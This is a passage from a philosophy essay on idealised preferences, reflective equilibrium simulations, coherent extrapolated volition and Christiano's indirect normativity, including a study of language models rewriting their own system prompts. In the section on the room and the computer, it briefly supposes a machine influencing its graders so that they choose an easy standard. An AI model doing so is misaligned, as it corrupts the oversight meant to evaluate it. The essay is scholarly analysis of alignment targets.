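Because the score depends on C0, the same end state can score differently for agents with different starting points. Suppose Ana starts where Freivogel's agent did, and Ben starts with s1, the negation of s2, and s3. Both could finish in the state just described. Account and systematicity would be the same for both, since neither depends on the starting point. Ben's faithfulness would be perfect because he has only added s4, whereas Ana now denies something she used to believe. If each measure runs from 0 to 1, Ana's score is lower than Ben's by 0.10 × (1 − F), where 0.10 is the weight on faithfulness and F is Ana's faithfulness, so the gap is at most 0.10. It could reach 0.44 with the largest weight on faithfulness for which Freivogel reports results.

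Runs can therefore converge on a result that suits one starting self better than another. Faithfulness is only a rough guide to whether the starting self would approve of the result. It depends on how many of Ana's starting judgments survive, not on how sure she was of each. She might gladly give up s2 after seeing the case for s4, or she might reject s4 because it forbids the bystander to switch the trolley.

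### How often simulated agents agree

For the main simulations, Freivogel used randomly generated arguments about seven sentences with no particular meaning. He created 13,000 sets of arguments and gave each set to two agents with different random starting commitments, which made 26,000 set-ups. The agents never exchanged information. When options tied, the program followed every branch.

Freivogel concentrated on the 13,621 set-ups in which the agent could reach at least one full equilibrium. The result was unique in 10,440 of them. In the other 3,181 (23 per cent), the same starting commitments could lead an agent to different results, depending only on how ties were broken. Both agents had a unique result in 2,444 pairs, and in 648 of these (27 per cent) the two results were the same.

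The 23 per cent figure is the bigger problem for the idealised-preference view because it concerns divergence within one person. A defender could reply, as with informed advisers, that something is valuable only if all of a person's equilibria support it. That might leave very little, and Freivogel did not measure how much the equilibria reached from the same starting point had in common.

He did look for weaker forms of agreement between agents. He calls two sets of commitments compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction, given the arguments. Among pairs of agents that both reached full equilibrium, 7 per cent had compatible commitments at the start and 31 per cent had compatible commitments at the end. Compatible pairs stayed compatible in 83 per cent of cases, and incompatible pairs became compatible in 27 per cent.

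Part of this increase comes from agents removing their own contradictions rather than from their views growing closer. A set of commitments that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other set, and many of the random starts contradicted themselves, while a full equilibrium never does. Freivogel also measured similarity sentence by sentence, which avoids this problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity rose modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

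Compatibility is the closest thing in these simulations to approval across runs, since agents with compatible views need not call each other's conclusions false, but it is still not very close. Two agents can be compatible because one has no opinion where the other has a strong one, and a single trivial contradiction makes them incompatible. Compatibility also doesn't measure how good or bad a world built on the other agent's conclusions would be.

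Reflection occasionally created conflict between agents whose starting judgments were compatible. In some of these pairs, the only theories that covered both agents' judgments were too unsystematic to score well. Each agent chose a neater theory that contradicted the other's, then revised its particular judgments to fit its theory. Similarly, Forethought's two groups agree that health is good until each pursues its own theory of wellbeing to the limit.

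Freivogel chose his main weights by searching for ones that helped agents reach full equilibrium, not by studying how people reason, so he repeated the simulations with other weights. In the table, "distinct results" is the median number of different end states when agents start from every possible set of commitments.

| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | One start, unique result | Two starts, same result | Compatible at start | Compatible at end | Distinct results |
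|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 (main weights) | 77% | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |

Agents agreed most when systematicity had the greatest weight, and least when it had the smallest weight and faithfulness had the greatest. Freivogel concludes that critics underestimate how much the search for simple, powerful theories moves people toward agreement. Critics could reply that this agreement comes from a preference he built into every agent. If equilibrium constitutes value, Carlsmith's point about such weighing rules applies, and a person who preferred messier principles would not be mistaken.

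### Whether anything goes

Some critics go further and claim that almost any view could survive reflection. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible starting point. An agent can accept, reject or ignore each of seven sentences, which gives 3^7 − 1 = 2,186 starts, excluding the agent with no commitments. Across the 30 sets, the median number of starts that led to a full equilibrium was 870, but the median number of distinct results was only 22.

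There are far fewer end states than starting points. The definition of full equilibrium guarantees some of this reduction, because an end state must be consistent and contain exactly what its theory entails, and most of the 2,186 positions do not qualify. Even so, 27 per cent of pairs matched, while two agents choosing at random among 22 equally likely results would match about 4.5 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough, because agents reach some results from many more starting points than others.

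By contrast, in all 30 cases every individual sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium and its negation in another. If one of the seven sentences had been Kelly and McGrath's judgment about random killing, some agent would have ended up accepting it without breaking any rule. But the results from a single starting point together included every sentence and every negation in only 8 of 30,879 set-ups.

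Freivogel does not think this is a serious problem, because people who discover that their equilibria differ drastically should become suspicious and reflect further. Scanlon and Tersman give the same reply, and isolated agents still cannot use it. Freivogel's simulations support the more limited defence that reflection greatly reduces the number of complete outlooks a person could end up with, though it does not exclude any particular moral claim.

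### Agents who consider one case at a time

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. Freivogel's agents survey every possible theory before choosing one, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's start with a principle and consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks of a new counterexample.

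They represent each case as a row of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the proportion of features on which another case can differ from it and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition, and the agent sorts the rest by its principle. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can drop the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or move the central case. It cannot reverse a verdict it has already given.

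One of their abstract examples can be retold with Giovanni. Four letters, each Y or N, record whether the child is nearby, whether nobody else can help, whether helping costs only money, and whether Giovanni caused the danger. He starts from the drowning child, YYYN, and thinks he must help in any case that differs from it in at most one feature. He then considers NYYY, a distant child whom he has put in danger and whom nobody else can help. He has the intuition that he must help, but the case differs from the drowning child in two features, so his principle does not cover it. He can repair the principle equally well by moving its centre to NYYN or to YYYY. Suppose the next case is NNYN, a distant child whom others could also help and whom Giovanni did not endanger, and that he has no intuition about it.

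| Centre of the revised principle | Drowning child (YYYN) | Distant child he endangered (NYYY) | Distant child whom others could help (NNYN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYYN | Must help | Must help | Must help |
| YYYY | Must help | Must help | No duty to help |

Both repairs are consistent with everything Giovanni has decided so far, and each changes only one feature of the central case. But only one of them commits him to helping distant children in general. If he chose between them at random, he would have no reason to prefer his end state to the one the other repair would have led to.

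Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents who never interacted, using rules that guaranteed each would reach an equilibrium. Agents who started with different principles usually ended in nearly ten different equilibria. Agents who started with the same principle still diverged, and they diverged more when they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle forced another choice. They came close to full agreement only when they also considered cases in the same order, ranked the features the same way and had the same habits for resolving conflicts. Even then, a little randomness in their choices could lead them to different equilibria. Giving agents intuitions that all tracked one important feature increased agreement only if they had few intuitions.

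Some of this divergence may come from the ban on reversing earlier verdicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter defend the ban as a simplification that makes equilibrium easier to reach. It does so for each agent alone, but it also makes early accidents permanent, whereas a person who could reopen old cases might undo them. This weakens their suggestion that real people would agree even less than these agents. In the model, agents who preferred to adjust their tolerance agreed more often than those who moved the central case, but this agreement was not always a success, because some of them became so strict that they accepted no cases at all.

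Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that actual communities agree largely because their members interact. Judges follow precedent, and teachers tell students which verdict on a thought experiment most philosophers accept. If this suspicion is correct, existing agreement among moral philosophers is poor evidence that people reflecting separately would agree.

### What small sentence sets can show

If the formal model captures the method fairly, seven sentences are enough to show that careful reflection does not always lead from one starting point to one result, and that it does not produce as many outlooks as there are starting points. The percentages, however, may not hold for larger sets of sentences. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harms before they have proof. It involved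 more than a hundred elements, which would allow over 3^100 positions, too many for a computer to search. He expects so many sentences to produce more ties and fewer unique results.

People's actual starting points might make agreement more likely, since human beings share a psychology and do not form their moral opinions at random. But other differences between people would make it less likely. The two agents in each of Freivogel's pairs accepted the same arguments and used the same weights, and differed only in their starting commitments, whereas real people also disagree about which arguments are valid and how much simplicity is worth.

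Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the 2021 model and three variants over a much wider range of conditions. They found that behaviour "depends crucially" on details such as the number of sentences and the weights, and they declined to draw general conclusions about how well the variants perform. Agents in all four versions had only low to medium success in reaching the best available states, and in three of the four they did worse as the number of sentences grew (closing chapter, *Summary*). Counting the places where simulated agents stop may therefore miss equilibria that a better search would find.

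### Language models that revise their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tried a comparable experiment on six language models. Each model started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and could write, test and adopt new versions until it chose to stop. Stroganov ran the experiment nine times with each model, for 54 runs in total.

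In this study, a run "converged" when the model declared that further changes would bring no benefit, whether or not the run resembled any other. Thirty-one runs converged. Two Claude models converged in every run, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine and once continued to its 101st version.

Stroganov found that clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. Stroganov also compared the value words in the final prompts, scoring each pair of prompts from 0 (no kinds of value words in common) to 1 (all the same kinds). The average score was 0.59 for pairs of runs from the same model and 0.48 for pairs from different models.

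Shared training explains this agreement better than shared reasons do. The three common values were already present in the first prompts the models wrote, so later revision did not produce them. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-revision, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. Companies had trained all six models as assistants, partly on human preferences, and may also have given them hidden instructions. Models that started with different values and moved towards each other would be better evidence of shared reasons. The overlap is also only in the wording of the prompts, not in the models' behaviour, and Stroganov did not ask any model to judge another's values.

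## Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes a goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than people. The machine should predict what all living people would want after a long idealisation, and act only where those predicted wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this because he did not trust any programmer, including himself, to write down the right moral principles.

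Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what a person wants in the sense that matters to someone trying to help. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A but his volition is box B. His volition is easy to work out here because learning where the diamond is would barely change him. It is harder to work out if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is how to design a powerful AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, his answer might depend on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. Even so, today's Fred, who does not know what a paperclip is, would not want a machine to cover the solar system in paperclips.

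### What the clauses change

In coherent extrapolated volition, a machine predicts what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

If Fred knew more, he would choose the right box, but he would still want a diamond. Yudkowsky expects the "knew more" clause to increase agreement, because many disputes arise from different guesses about facts.

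Thinking faster means having more time or more mental capacity. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought. Here too the goal stays the same. But a person who can consider many more arguments may also change her goals, and the more her mind has grown, the harder it is for her present self to understand the change.

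The third clause changes goals directly. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve because he hates him, but has made up the justification that Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of his volition. The clause would settle Harriet's conflict in the same way, since she wishes she did not want her co-worker to suffer. It would not change the goals of Gibbard's Caligula, who has no wish to be kinder.

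A questioner asked Yudkowsky whether the wisest people's wishes should count for more. He replied that the machine has to start from people's present idea of wisdom, not a wiser person's, work out how they would revise it if they knew more, and then repeat the step with the revised idea. This avoids the circle that Carlsmith describes, but the result may depend on the first definition. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions might lead to different stable results, each of them best by its own standard, and says he would not mind as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. But the process guarantees only that each result is approved by the standards it ends with, and a result could meet those standards without being a nice place by anyone's present ones.

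### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become less trustworthy, and calls the measures ad hoc.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Distance therefore bears on whether the starting self would approve, but it does not cover every case. If today's Giovanni understood a conclusion perfectly, found it repellent and would never be argued out of that reaction, the conclusion would fit none of the three distances.

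Spread is how unpredictable the result of the extrapolation is. A person might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can compute in advance. If spread is large, runs from the same starting point would produce different results, which leaves open whether each run would approve of the others' results.

Muddle is how much the result conflicts with itself. A person is muddled if she would reject a banana when given one and complain bitterly when not given one. Muddle matters for approval by the end state, because a person whose finished values make every available outcome unacceptable will also reject any process that leads to one. Being free of muddle is the weakest of the three tests, and even the man brainwashed into caring about paperclips passes it.

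Yudkowsky suggested that all three should weaken the case for doing something more than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

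### Growing up together

The fourth clause conflicts with the condition of isolation. Yudkowsky says the machine should not extrapolate the person someone would become by making decisions "alone in a padded cell". People influence one another, so the solitary version would be a poor prediction. He also expects social life to make people kinder.

However, the clause also allows the influence that isolation was meant to prevent, so the extrapolated people may agree only because a few of them were persuasive. Yudkowsky would let the machine exclude social influences that people would judge not worth including, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. But people who have already been manipulated may misjudge which influences taught them something.

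Some independence is still possible, because Yudkowsky wants the machine to consider a range of possible histories, in each of which all of humanity reflects together without contact with the other histories. If humanity reached the same view in nearly all of them, the luck of one gifted speaker could not explain the agreement, but something common to every history could. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 80 per cent of people would turn out selfish after extrapolation and 20 per cent would care about fairness. The majority might then vote to exclude the minority, or to ensure that it grew up selfish too. All the histories could end in complete agreement on a world that the original minority would have hated.

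He also gives a reason to expect agreement even if people don't influence one another. When two peoples hate each other, their wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King each wished everyone well, so their wishes add up. The wishes of such people could add up even if they had never met, provided enough of them remain well-wishers after extrapolation.

### Three groups and five possible acts

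Suppose the machine has extrapolated three groups: naturalists, mathematicians and monks. The invented scores below show how much each group prefers an act to leaving things as they are, which scores 0.

| Possible act | Naturalists | Mathematicians | Monks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a plague that would kill everyone | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Prevent anyone from creating conscious beings to torture | +8 | +6 | +9 |
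| Turn the other planets into nature reserves | +7 | −5 | −4 |
| Turn them into computers that do mathematics | −6 | +8 | −5 |
| Turn them into monasteries | −4 | −6 | +7 |

If the machine acts only where all three scores are positive, it prevents the plague and the torture and leaves the planets alone. No group gets the future it wants most, but each avoids two futures it dislikes. All three groups would also prefer this to drawing lots for the planets, because a fair draw would be worth (7 − 6 − 4)/3 = −1 to the naturalists, −1 to the mathematicians and about −0.7 to the monks.

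The answer changes if the groups dislike each other's plans less. If every negative score were −1, the draw would be worth about +1.7 to the naturalists and the monks and +2 to the mathematicians, so all three would agree to hold it. A machine that evaluated only the five acts in the table would miss this agreement. Agreement therefore depends on which compromises are offered as well as on people's values.

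If unanimity is required, the machine never has to compare one group's 7 with another's. But every group also gets a veto, so a fourth group that wanted to torture created beings could block the second prohibition. Yudkowsky would instead weigh how many people hold a wish, how strongly they hold it and how muddled it is, so that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. This would require a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, which he does not provide.

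Bargaining between the groups raises a further difficulty, which Yudkowsky explains in a 2023 note to his later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a bargaining scheme in which, if talks fail, each party has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding the flaw in this scheme. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future 0, failed talks are worth at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. They would be better off with an empty future, so the 1 per cent could demand all the world's resources in exchange for not making a hell. If the fallback is that the machine does nothing, as in the table, a hostile group cannot use the machine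 to threaten anyone with hell, although it can still refuse to help stop the plague.

### Whether thin agreement is enough

Two prohibitions give no guidance on what to build, and billions of people might agree on even less than three groups do. LessWrong's reference entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge as one of the proposal's two main problems.

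In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, and said that if so, the machine must not force an answer. The programmers could then try a slightly different definition of what people want. Arbital expresses more confidence that people would agree on something. It says that if an extrapolation found no agreement even against turning everyone into paperclips, the programmers should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly. That advice is sensible, but it raises Enoch's worry about choosing a procedure because of its results. The worry is least serious for prohibitions that nearly everyone supports today.

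Yudkowsky's main reply is that the result is meant to prescribe little. LessWrong quotes him as saying that by "coherent" he means that the machine should act only on the parts that cohere, not that he predicts people will agree. Where the extrapolation could go several ways, the machine should keep acceptable options open. It would stop people from being turned into paperclips without interfering with their choice of pizza toppings. He compares this to "emergency first aid", after which people would make their own decisions, eventually by voting directly. In the example, the planets would stay as they are until the naturalists, the mathematicians and the monks agreed on something more.

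This is a good reply where waiting does little harm, as with the planets. But a commenter on Arbital points out that many people care about the world at large as well as their own lives, and that these wishes conflict because satisfying any of them uses up resources. Waiting only postpones that conflict. Prohibitions can also close options that later people would have wanted. Yudkowsky noticed a related problem two days after writing the essay's main text. If major changes require broad agreement, people may never be able to replace the programmers' initial rules, including the rule that requires agreement. He therefore reclassified his rules about coherence, including the preference for preventing over doing, as features that people might later choose for their world. The machine's starting instructions could include them only if they did not make those instructions too hard to replace.

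### The Last Judge

The machine might also extrapolate badly. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would see the predicted outcome before the machine acted and answer only yes or no. The judge could stop the machine but could not ask for changes, because that would give one person control of the future. Repeated refusals would also give the judge some control. Choosing among three attempts gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, and choosing among sixteen gives 4. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts. Arbital adds that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

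A judge who understands too little may reject a good result. Yudkowsky imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. Ancient Greeks who admired glorious death in battle would be horrified by a future without it. But if nobody checks the result beforehand, a fault in the machine will go unnoticed until it has acted.

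The programmers could try to solve this by extrapolating the judge as well, until the judge understood the result. Arbital describes such a check, meant to protect against a selfish majority. The machine would extrapolate the project's contributors and let their extrapolated selves accept or reject the result of extrapolating humanity. If they rejected it, the machine would repeat the extrapolation without those parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If they rejected the second result too, the machine would shut down. This check could reveal that the contributors and the majority want different things, but it might miss a fault in the extrapolation itself, because the same fault might have corrupted the judges.

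A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) suggests, as a compromise, that a person who changes his own mind with powerful technology should first set limits on what he can do later, which his later self could remove only by convincing his present self. The commenter admits that this is dangerous if the later self is much smarter and evil. Another participant suggests trying out each change for a while, then restoring the earlier self to review the record and decide whether to keep the change. Short trials would catch sudden disasters, but longer ones would be needed to catch a slow drift in which each of thousands of steps looks reasonable. A Last Judge who followed an extrapolation in stages like this could probably assess its results at medium distance, but would still be unable to assess them at long distance.

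Even an unextrapolated judge could recognise an obvious malfunction, such as a world full of paperclips. Yudkowsky gives a harder case, in which extrapolated humanity decides to let infants develop solely according to what is already in their minds. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become a human adult, so the infants would grow into something else. The judge would see grieving parents and read learned philosophical arguments defending the policy, and would have to decide whether humanity had made moral progress or the machine had malfunctioned. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about a person's own idealised self. Yudkowsky does not claim to have resolved it, but he says he would hand the world over to a volition he could not comprehend only if he could comprehend the reason for doing so.

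### The proposal's later status

Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that he might scrap the idea within a year, but he has kept it as an ideal. Arbital describes it as the best thing to do with a superintelligence if its builders can reliably give it very complicated goals, but far too difficult for a first attempt. It recommends that the first such AI carry out a limited task, and suggests that people might agree in advance to use extrapolated volition for the second. Such an agreement would be easier to reach before anyone knew the result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on an experiment before seeing the outcome. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued more generally that AI developers will not get the unlimited retries that science usually depends on. His 2023 note adds that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not try to implement extrapolated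 volition at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

People now often use the term for the idealised values of a single person. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that most people, including dictators, would want a world of flourishing and fulfilled beings once they had reflected and no longer had to fight to stay in power. It allows that people might diverge radically as they reflect, and that a few might create new people in order to torture them. One commenter replies that cruelty can outlast its original reasons, so a zealot who stopped believing in God might still want hell to exist. Both sides are largely guessing, since nobody has observed such minds. But extrapolating one person alone removes two protections in Yudkowsky's proposal: the objections of everyone else and the influence of growing up among them.

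## One person reflecting alone with unlimited computation

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a machine's goal be defined by what one person would conclude after thinking for as long as necessary with an unlimited computer, without anyone else's objections or influence. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's phrase for giving a machine a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. Christiano did not think the proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction.

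### Picking out the person

Christiano's method needs only a record of what a person perceives and does, so nobody has to understand how the person's brain works. Suppose the person is Giovanni. Let x_1, …, x_n be what he sees on a screen over some period, and let y_1, …, y_n be what he types in response. The model of Giovanni is the shortest computer program p such that

p(x_1, …, x_t) = y_t for every t from 1 to n.

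A program could satisfy this condition by storing all of Giovanni's replies in a list, but the list would grow with the record. If the record is long enough, a program that works out the replies roughly as he does will be shorter than the list, and it will also reply to things he has never seen.

A year earlier, Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) had described how a search for the shortest program can go wrong. If simple laws govern the whole universe, the shortest program might compute the universe's entire history and output what happens at Giovanni's keyboard. It would match the record perfectly but contain no separate description of Giovanni, so it could not predict what he would do in a room that never existed. The search could also go wrong if someone with far greater resources were simulating Giovanni, because the shortest program might then describe the simulator.

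In a reply to the question *What is paul-boxing?* (a nickname for the proposal), Christiano considers the worry that minds are fragile, so that a slightly wrong model would behave quite unlike the person. He thinks fragility makes the person easier to pick out, because a wrong model will soon make a prediction that conflicts with the record. That is a good answer for errors that show up in ordinary behaviour. But Giovanni's record doesn't cover centuries of solitary thought, so two models could match it equally well and still disagree after a hundred simulated years.

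Christiano came to think that other methods had mostly replaced this way of specifying a person. He considered the rest of the proposal more important and called it "explicit" extrapolation, which means finding out what the person would actually do in a favourable environment.

### The room and the computer

The model of Giovanni enters a hypothetical room with a computer of unlimited power, where he can spend centuries thinking about what is good. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, compares the resulting definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is a definite number although nobody could compute it by counting. A machine could pursue Giovanni's conclusion without running the simulation, by reasoning about what he would probably conclude. People can already be fairly sure, for example, that he would not ask for a solar system full of paperclips.

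With unlimited computation, Giovanni does not have to stay alone. He could look for a program that reproduces the history of Earth, find other people in it and simulate them as colleagues. They could set up universities and courts, criticise one another's arguments and design assistants more intelligent than themselves. Christiano has said that the "Finding Earth" and "Extrapolation" sections of his write-up describe something a bit like Carlsmith's ghost civilisation, an imagined society that explores questions of value on a person's behalf. For the purpose of comparison with other runs, the run is still isolated, because nobody outside can influence it.

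The process ends by returning a single number, U, which the machine tries to maximise. For example, Giovanni and his colleagues could use their computer to work out what the machine does in the real world and grade the result from 0 to 1. On the idealised-preference view, whatever would earn a higher grade is more valuable for Giovanni.

This arrangement gives the machine a reason to influence the graders. If they study its behaviour before choosing a standard, it might behave in ways that lead them to choose an easy one. An early critic thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another participant answered that the people inside should take no input from the machine until they know enough to do so safely.

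Christiano proposed leaving the philosophy to someone with a more relaxed schedule, because people under threat of catastrophe have little time for it. A sceptic compared this to building a city on the moon to solve global warming, and said that people might as well tackle the problem themselves. The comparison is partly wrong, because nobody has to build the room where this person would reflect. It does apply to the difficulty of describing the room correctly, since the people with little time must still do that themselves.

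### What could go wrong in the room

Isolation frees Giovanni from threats, deadlines and the need to hold opinions that please his friends. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes Christiano's design because it assumes little about metaethics, and observes that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play. If those games distort values that Giovanni already has, isolation should help. But if much of the content of his values came from the games, he may have too little to work from once he is alone, and his conclusions may depend on arbitrary details of his surroundings.

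*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives examples of such accidents. A designer might leave hunger out of the simulation because hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, or include it because being able to go hungry helps people sympathise with others who suffer. The designer must also decide whether Giovanni can go for walks and how long the run should last. Any of these seemingly technical decisions could change Giovanni's conclusions, and he would have no other run to compare them with.

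The essay also discusses the hope that such differences would not matter in the end. In its analogy, people explore a landscape of possible values, and some stop on small hills. If one peak shone brightly enough for all of them to see, they would eventually go there. Nobody knows whether such a peak exists. If it does not, then when Giovanni's values stop changing, we learn only that he has settled on one of the hills.

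Giovanni might also go mad. Wei Dai thinks a person probably would after even a few years of thinking alone, and considers it more urgent to work out how a group of simulated people should live together at the start. Another participant in these discussions suggested a virtual town with at least 30 inhabitants, ideally a few hundred, including friends and family. Boredom would be harder to notice than madness. Giovanni might give an answer because he was tired of the question, and it would still count as his considered view under the definition.

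Unlimited computation also makes self-persuasion easier. Giovanni could have the computer generate a million arguments for a conclusion he finds comfortable and show him the most convincing. If he then altered his own memory, or handed the remaining work to an assistant built on that conclusion, he or the assistant might spend the following centuries only elaborating the mistake. Dai suggests that the person spend the first few years working out how to guard against unwanted changes in his values. This would help, but Giovanni would have to choose the safeguards at the stage when he was most likely to choose badly.

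A reflection made up of hours that are each almost certainly harmless can still go wrong, because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 stages independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting Giovanni, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. An inductive argument that the whole process is safe might also start from the fact that hardly any ordinary page of text corrupts a reader's values within an hour, but this may not hold for pages that a powerful computer has selected for their persuasiveness.

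### Small steps that each approve the next

In a later comment on *On the limits of idealized values*, Christiano agreed with Carlsmith that "what an idealised version of me would judge good" does not work as a definition of goodness, but thought it a useful rule of thumb for people too busy competing or averting disaster to work out what is good directly. They could begin with changes they would readily trust, such as removing the risk of extinction, and let their improved selves decide how to continue. Because almost any end state can approve of itself, he proposed "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". Carlsmith thought this a reasonable process to defer to.

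A person can approve of each change in his values and still reject where the changes lead. Suppose a number on a line can represent a person's values, and Giovanni's are at 0 today. At every stage, he accepts a change of up to 1 and rejects any result more than 5 away from his values at that stage. If he takes twenty steps of 1 in the same direction, he approves of each step as he takes it and ends at 20, but today he would reject every result from the sixth step onward.

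The steps could go in different directions. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, the final self would be more than 5 from the start in about 26 per cent of twenty-step runs and about 62 per cent of hundred-step runs. Two runs could also drift in opposite directions and end up further from each other than either is from the start.

A rule that every later self must also lie within distance 5 of the starting self would block this. The people running the process could enforce it by keeping the starting self available to consult. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain, could preserve entire minds so that others could ask them about later choices. The preserved Giovanni would reliably judge what today's Giovanni accepts because he would have learned nothing since.

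The rule would also stop Giovanni at 5 if he needed to move 8 units to overcome a prejudice. Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800 would have used such a veto against interracial marriage. A more flexible rule might require each self to be within 5 of the self ten steps earlier, but Giovanni could then move 10 units in twenty steps, and farther with more steps. Even the strict rule does not guarantee that separate runs would approve of each other. If one stopped at 5 and another at −5, they would be 10 apart, and each would reject the other. To guarantee mutual approval, both would have to stay within 2.5 of the start.

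*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Fixed values may lock in a mistaken morality, while values that evolve freely may drift beyond anything people would recognise as moral. The essay recommends preserving a few fundamental commitments and letting everything else change. Giovanni might insist that he never become indifferent to children's suffering and leave his other opinions open. He could then travel much further than 5 units in other respects, but he would have to choose the protected commitments before reflection had improved his judgment.

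Christiano expected the simple version of the rule to lose its value quickly, once people had fixed the most obvious problems and had to decide which further idealisations were best. He also admitted that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgments, because a person has conflicting desires and different improvements strengthen different ones. If Giovanni began by removing his guilt, he might think more calmly, but he would also weaken his main motive for helping distant children. Christiano noted that the problem is easier to see in groups, where an early reform can change who holds power.

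### Selves that choose their successors' worldviews

Giovanni's successive selves approve or reject a change based on how far it takes them. *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Liu, 2026) studies selves that look further ahead. In the theory, which comes from Bernheim, Braghieri, Martínez-Marquina and Zuckerman (2021), a consumer chooses the worldview through which she will judge her experiences. Each self picks an action for today and a worldview for tomorrow, but cannot bind later selves. The consumer may hold a pure worldview or a mixture of several.

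Let U(α, x) be the value of action x by worldview α. A self who now holds α judges a future in which she holds β and does x by the sum

(1 − λ)·U(β, x) + λ·U(α, x).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives her present worldview. A high λ means she is reluctant to see things through a worldview she does not yet hold.

We can retell Liu's main example with Giovanni, keeping Liu's payoffs. Giovanni is now divided equally between favouring people near him and treating everyone alike.

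| Action | By the partial worldview | By the impartial worldview | By an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spend everything on people nearby | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Give everything to distant strangers | −3 | 1 | −1 |

Giovanni currently prefers the compromise. If he became wholly partial, he would spend everything on people nearby and value that at 1, though he now values it at −1. If λ is the weight he gives his present values, his overall assessment of the change is (1 − λ)·1 + λ·(−1) = 1 − 2λ. At λ = 0.3 this is 0.4, which is better than the compromise, and at λ = 0.7 it is −0.4, which is worse.

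Liu proves that this comparison determines the outcome in every stationary equilibrium, where each self follows the same rule and makes its best choice given what later selves will do. If λ is below 1/2, Giovanni adopts a pure worldview after one period and keeps it. If λ is above 1/2, he keeps the compromise forever, even though he could adopt a pure worldview without penalty and would never leave it once he had. At exactly 1/2, either can happen. The threshold is lower with more worldviews (0.375 for three with the same payoffs) because an evenly divided self has less sympathy with any one of them.

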